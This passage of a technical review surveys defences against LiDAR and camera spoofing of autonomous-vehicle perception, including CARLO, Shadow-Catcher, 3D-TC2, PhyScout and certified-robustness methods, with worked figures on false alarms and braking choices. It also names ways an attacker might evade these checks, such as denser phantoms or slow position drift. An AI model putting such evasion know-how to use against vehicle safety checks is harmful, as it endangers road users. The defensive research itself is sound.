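Sun, Cao and colleagues tested CARLO on phantoms 5 to 8 m ahead. For attacks using 200 false points, CARLO cut the success rate from more than 95% to less than 9.5%. The average across smaller and larger clusters fell to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects that CARLO rejected were false, and the real ones it rejected were all at least 40 m away. The 99.5% figure depends on how many phantoms the test contained, because every rejection would be a mistake on a drive without an attacker.

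SVF builds a similar idea into the detector. In the LiDAR's front view, a real car's points form a compact patch, while a phantom's points are scattered among points from the background. Earlier detectors combined this view with a 3D view, but they remained as vulnerable as before because the 3D features dominated. SVF therefore first runs a separate network on the front view to score how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, then gives the main detector these scores along with the points.

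This defense reduced the average attack success rate to 2.3%, but ordinary detection got slightly worse. For cars in KITTI's moderate-difficulty category, average precision fell from 76.9% to 74.1% in one detector and from 78.6% to 76.6% in another. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) object in *Shadow-Catcher* that missing real objects may be more dangerous than the attack. The loss of precision would affect every drive, while attacks are presumably rare.

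Both defences assume that the attacker can inject at most 200 points. Sun, Cao and colleagues measured that limit on a VLP-16, an older LiDAR, and acknowledge that about 1,500 well-placed points would look like a real vehicle to any such software. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues later injected more than 6,000 points into a VLP-16, so the assumption no longer holds for that sensor.

### Missing shadows

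A solid object also blocks the LiDAR's view of the ground behind it, leaving an empty region in the point cloud. Hau and colleagues examined 607 objects in 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found such a shadow behind 98.3% of them. Their check, Shadow-Catcher, calculates where the shadow should be. For an object of height h whose far side is at distance d from a LiDAR mounted at height H, the shadow's length is

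l = dh / (H − h).

A child 1.2 m tall, standing 6 m from a LiDAR mounted at 1.8 m, should cast a shadow 12 m long. Shadow-Catcher looks for points in the lowest 20 cm of that region. Real shadows contain a few stray points, mostly near their edges, so a simple count would raise too many false alarms. Shadow-Catcher instead gives each point a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the object and from the shadow's centre line, and combines the weights into an anomaly score.

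It flagged 94% of false cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. The mistakes usually happened when a larger object stood behind a smaller one and put points in the smaller one's shadow. As described earlier, Hallyburton and colleagues' rebuilt version did much worse.

The method also has a short range. A LiDAR usually records only the strongest return from each pulse, so every false point erases the genuine point behind it, and a dense enough phantom creates its own shadow. At 5 to 10 m, a patch of road 2 m square returns about 860 points, and an attacker with 200 false points can erase less than a quarter of them. At 15 to 20 m, it returns about 200, and the attacker can erase them all. Hau and colleagues therefore claim protection only up to 10 m. A car at 20 m/s needs almost 29 m to stop even under hard braking, so phantoms beyond the protected range could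 still make it brake.

Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, reversed the procedure by searching for empty regions first and then looking for the obstacle that must have caused each one. This can recover an object that the detector misses, as long as the object still blocks the laser. The altered cone and the foil boards described earlier hide objects while leaving solid surfaces in the laser's path, so their shadows might reveal them, though nobody appears to have tried this.

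### Objects with no past

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes 3D-TC2, a check based on the fact that a real car does not suddenly appear 8 m ahead. A motion-prediction network uses 20 earlier LiDAR scans to predict what should occupy each cell of a grid seen from above. 3D-TC2 flags a currently detected car as false if the network predicted only background for most of the cells inside the car's box.

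The researchers added one phantom to each of 362 frames from nuScenes. The table covers the phantoms that the detector accepted as real and gives the share that 3D-TC2 flagged.

| False object | With the PointPillars detector | With the SECOND detector |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% |

Even the 95% for cyclists is misleading. In unattacked scenes, the prediction network labelled only 12 of the 989 grid cells in nearby cyclists' boxes as cyclist. The check requires a majority, so it would presumably flag most real cyclists too.

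The reported speed of 41 checks a second combines the researchers' measurements with processing times from other papers, and it is based on the faster detector. With SECOND, which takes 50 milliseconds per scan, the same calculation gives about 18 checks a second, which is still fast enough for a LiDAR that scans ten times a second.

The larger weakness is that each phantom existed in a single frame. You and colleagues leave attacks over several frames to future work. An attacker could introduce a phantom far away and move it closer, as Hallyburton and colleagues did with their false car at an intersection, so that it had a history by the time it was close enough to affect the vehicle's driving. A child who runs out from behind a van has almost no history, and a check that treats this as a sign of forgery would reject a real child just when the vehicle needs to react.

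*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which uses an object's past movement to check its category rather than its existence. If a patch makes the camera's software label a car as a person, the object still moves like a car, and the mismatch triggers an alarm. The check also uses the speed of the vehicle carrying the camera, so an attacker who knows about the check must forge a category that fits the object's apparent movement. PercepGuard detected 99% of attacks by such attackers, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

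### Position claims against the camera

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the camera to check the other software's estimates of the car's position and surroundings. The program finds distinctive points in each image, such as corners, and calculates their 3D positions from successive frames. It then predicts where each point should appear next if the estimates are correct, and measures how far the observed points are from the predicted ones.

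Suppose false satellite signals shift the car's estimated position sideways by 0.2 m. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 20 m ahead should then move 10 pixels in the image. If the car has not moved sideways, the point stays where it is, and the error is 10 pixels. A sudden jump in the estimated position would make the program lose track of its points, so it uses a different rule and raises an alarm if the position jumps while the images continue smoothly.

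The same principle exposes a false obstacle. Suppose the detector reports an obstacle 10 m away, but its box in the image contains only the corner of a kerb 30 m away, 100 pixels from the image centre. When the car drives 1 m forward, a corner at 10 m would move outwards by 11 pixels, but this one moves by only about 3. If a known obstacle disappears from the detector's list, the program predicts where it should be in the image. If its image points are still there, someone has probably hidden it from the detector.

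Xu and colleagues tested five kinds of attack in a simulator by altering messages inside Apollo. In one, they moved the claimed position sideways by 0.2 m in each of ten successive frames. The program's error measure rose from near zero to 132, above the threshold of 40. PhyScout raised its alarms within 55 to 75 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Apollo needs 208 milliseconds to turn false data into a driving command, so an alarm can arrive before the car reacts.

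In the much more limited physical test, a small robot drove indoors at 1 m/s towards real and altered stop signs. PhyScout detected every altered sign and raised no false alarms, but the study describes at most 60 runs with real signs, which is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of nearly 5%.

PhyScout depends entirely on the camera. Xu and colleagues exclude thick fog, very dim light and attacks that alter large parts of the image, and they acknowledge that relying on one sensor creates a single point of failure.

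Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) combine several kinds of evidence in *PhySense*. Their system represents objects and their relationships as a graph across space and time, and looks for the interpretation that best fits the whole scene. A stop sign floating over the middle of a lane, for example, would fit poorly even if the sign itself looked perfect. They tested the system on recorded data and in real driving, and report that it resists attackers who know the defence.

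### Leaving out the odd input

An alarm is not always necessary. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, train a model to ignore a corrupted input. For three inputs, the model makes four fused versions of the features. One version, F₀, uses everything, while F₁, F₂ and F₃ each leave out one input. An "odd-one-out" network compares the inputs and gives each version a weight, and the result is

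F = o₀F₀ + o₁F₁ + o₂F₂ + o₃F₃,

where the weights add up to 1. If the second input contradicts the other two, o₂ should be close to 1, so that the false features have almost no influence. During training, the researchers attack one input at a time and teach the network to identify it.

Under attack, the method outperformed earlier defences by 7.8 to 25.2 percentage points in recognising actions, 19.7 to 48.2 in detecting objects and 1.6 to 6.7 in judging sentiment. Its performance on unaltered data did not fall.

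The training assumes that only one input is false. If two inputs show the same phantom object, the correct third input disagrees with them, and the network may discard it.

### What the certificates guarantee

Experiments show only that particular attacks failed, whereas a certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack below a stated size can change the result. Two methods from 2024 extend such guarantees to models that combine sensors, but they cover quite different kinds of change.

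MMCert, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, limits how many elements the attacker may alter in each input, such as pixels in a colour image and in a depth image. The alterations themselves can be as extreme as the attacker likes. The method runs the model many times, each time on a small random sample of elements from both inputs, and takes a vote. Samples that contain no altered element produce the same votes as before. If each input has n elements, of which the method samples k and the attacker alters r, the probability that a sample avoids every altered element is about

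q = (1 − k/n)²ʳ.

An attacker can therefore change at most a share 1 − q of the votes. The winner stays the same if it led the runner-up by more than 2(1 − q), because each changed vote can take one vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up.

For images of 100,000 pixels and samples of 1,000, q is 0.82 if the attacker alters 10 pixels in each image, and a lead of 37 percentage points is enough. If the attacker alters 35 pixels in each, q falls below 0.5 and even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. Smaller samples tolerate more altered pixels but show the model less of the scene. To withstand a 20-by-20-pixel patch in one image, the model would have to work from fewer than 174 of the 100,000 pixels. MMCert's guarantee therefore covers scattered altered pixels more readily than a printed poster. In tests on finding the road in an image and recognising emotions from video and sound,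 MMCert performed better than a single-input certificate adapted to the same tasks.

COMMIT, by Huang, Chu and colleagues, covers rotations and shifts of an object within a stated range. It rests on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the inputs many times and uses the typical result. In the simplest case, suppose that the model gives a certain answer with probability p under this noise. If the camera data then change by δ_C and the LiDAR data by δ_L, the probability is still at least

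Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(δ_C²/σ_C² + δ_L²/σ_L²)),

where σ_C and σ_L are the noise levels for the two sensors and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.99 and changes of 0.6 and 0.8 times the noise level, the square root is 1 and the guaranteed probability is 0.91. Separate noise levels are useful because pixel values and distances have different scales.

Even a small rotation changes many pixels, so COMMIT divides the range of angles or positions into small steps and certifies each one. It gives lower limits for both object detection and the fit of the bounding box. In a driving simulator, the certified results for fused models were up to 48.39% higher than for single-sensor models. This is evidence that fusion helps with unusual positions and angles. The certification does not cover injected laser points or an optimised pattern on a car, because neither is a rotation or a shift.

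### Which sensor is wrong?

Comparing two sensors can reveal a conflict but not which sensor is wrong. A majority vote among three gives the right answer only if at most one is wrong. If an attacker makes f sensors report the same false object, one uncompromised sensor is enough to reveal a disagreement, so f + 1 sensors are enough to raise an alarm. Outvoting the compromised sensors takes 2f + 1 sensors in total.

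A single object that deceives both the camera and the LiDAR gives a fusion defence two wrong readings. Such defences assume that most sensors are correct, which is partly why Hau and colleagues designed Shadow-Catcher to use only LiDAR.

Checks against physics replace voting among sensors with assumptions about the scene. CARLO relies on a vehicle blocking most laser pulses, which is truer of a van than of a bicycle. 3D-TC2 relies on its earlier scans being genuine, and PhyScout relies on the camera not being compromised. Running several of these checks together adds up their false alarms, but it should also make attacks harder, because a phantom object would need a plausible shadow, a history and matching image points at once.

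### How false alarms add up

As with the timing check, a false-alarm rate of 1% at ten checks a second means 360 false alarms an hour. Checking every object separately produces even more. The KITTI scenes that Hau and colleagues examined contained five objects on average, and Shadow-Catcher's first stage flagged 6.9% of real objects. At ten scans a second, that is about 3.5 false flags every second. A second stage, which sorts flagged objects by the pattern of points in their shadows, can correct some of these.

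Requiring several alarms in a row works well only if false alarms are independent. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, three independent false alarms in a row would occur about once in 28 hours. But the causes usually persist. A tall lorry parked behind a pedestrian spoils the pedestrian's shadow in scan after scan. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of leading to another in the next check, the 360 false alarms an hour form about 72 runs, and 46 of those last for at least three checks. The rule would then reduce false alarms from 360 to 46 an hour, but it would delay each genuine alarm by two checks, or 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m.

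A car could also ignore mismatches that do not affect its driving. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues point out that a sensor error matters only if it survives fusion and the later software and changes what the vehicle does. A doubtful object on the far pavement needs an alarm only if the car's planned path depends on it. This should remove many false alarms with few drawbacks, but whenever the plan changed, the software would have to recheck the objects it had ignored.

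### Attackers who know about the check

Most of these checks scored well against attackers who did not try to evade them. The 3D-TC2 paper (You et al.), for example, describes an attacker who knows exactly how the check works, but the phantoms in its tests make no use of that knowledge. Tests in which the attacker adapts are more informative, but how informative depends on what the attacker tries to do.

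| Check | What the adapted attack tried to do | Result | An obvious attack left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Shrink the phantom's box | Failed | More than 200 false points |
| SVF | Raise the phantom's front-view score | Stayed below 0.2; real cars average 0.73 | More than 200 false points |
| Shadow-Catcher | Make a real object's shadow look false | Needed at least 200 points | Denser phantoms with forged shadows |
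| 3D-TC2 | No adapted attack | – | A phantom that approaches over many scans |
| PhyScout | Raise the error for an honest scene | Little effect | A drift slow enough to stay below the threshold |

The attack on CARLO could only move and rotate the false points as a group. Sun, Cao and colleagues observe that this hardly changes the size of the box, so the attack had little chance of reaching its goal. Its failure is weak evidence that the check is strong. The later finding that CARLO stops almost none of the attacks in line with a real vehicle supports this.

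The PhyScout tests include two attacks that try to raise the error measure and cause a false alarm, but the threat that matters most is someone spoofing satellite signals, who would want to keep the error low. To disturb the measure in one recorded scene, an attacker had to move more than 62% of the image points. Optimised patches up to 96 pixels wide also had little effect, although the published results for the largest patch can't be quite right, since the average error exceeds the maximum. The tested drift of 0.2 m per frame amounts to 6 m/s at 30 frames a second, which is a very crude attack. A drift of 1 cm per frame would still carry the car out of its lane within seconds, and Xu and colleagues do not report whether the program would detect it.

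Shadow-Catcher's test deserves more credit, because Hau and colleagues recognised that their defence gave attackers a new target. An attacker who cannot add a convincing phantom might place a few points in a real pedestrian's shadow to make the check reject the pedestrian. The test's second stage therefore looks for dense clusters of points, which phantoms' shadows usually contain and real objects' shadows rarely do. An attacker would have to inject at least 200 points in suitable places to imitate these clusters.

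### What the car should do next

An alarm about a suspected phantom leaves the car with a choice between braking for something that may not exist and driving into something that may. Let p be the probability that the object is false, B the cost of braking needlessly and C the cost of hitting a real object. Ignoring the object is the better choice only if

p > C / (B + C).

If a collision is a thousand times as bad as needless braking, p has to exceed 99.9%. Shadow-Catcher's results fall far short of that. Even if 1% of all detected objects were phantoms, an extraordinary rate of attack, an object flagged by its first stage would have only a 12% chance of being false, so the car should still treat it as real, at least until other evidence accumulates. For 3D-TC2, You and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Because the check's judgements are imperfect, they recommend that the vehicle avoid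 the collision. They also suggest using the check to investigate incidents afterwards.

Sun, Cao and colleagues consider emergency braking safer when an attacker can inject enough points to imitate a real vehicle. Braking limits the harm but also produces the sudden stop that many phantom attacks are meant to cause.

Alarms about hidden objects are easier to act on. If a shadow or a set of image points suggests an obstacle that the detector has missed, responding to the alarm causes at worst an unnecessary slowdown, while ignoring it could kill someone. A car could therefore reasonably use a lower threshold for these alarms than for suspected phantoms.

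PhyScout proposes that the control software ignore the action that the false data would cause. This makes sense for a moment if the action is a steering correction based on a false position, because the car continues along its lane. The car then needs another way to find the lane. The lane-line check, for example, uses whichever source seems more reliable to guide the car to a stop. Ignoring a braking command is dangerous, because a false alarm about the data would cancel a real emergency stop.

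When a check finds a conflict between sensors, the car can slow gently instead of braking fully or not reacting. Suppose a car at 20 m/s needs half a second to resolve the conflict. If it keeps its speed and then brakes at 7 m/s², it stops after 38.6 m. If it slows at 2 m/s² during that half second, it stops after 35.5 m. The gentle braking reduces its speed by only 1 m/s if the alarm is false, and shortens the stopping distance by 3 m if the obstacle is real. It also limits the disruption caused by an attacker who only wants to make cars stop, and who therefore only has to trigger the check, not defeat it.

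Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, addresses a related problem, how a car should respond to radio warnings from other cars. The car can accept a warning, drop it, quarantine it or pass it to a roadside computer for a second opinion. Medam favours the last option in doubtful cases, because dropping a genuine emergency-braking warning is also a safety failure. The car has 10 milliseconds for its first decision and the roadside computer has up to 50, so both can finish within the 100 milliseconds between messages. The roadside computer can compare reports from several vehicles, including some that the attacker has not reached. Medam reports no simulations or road tests of the design, and a car would still have to decide alone on roads without such a computer.
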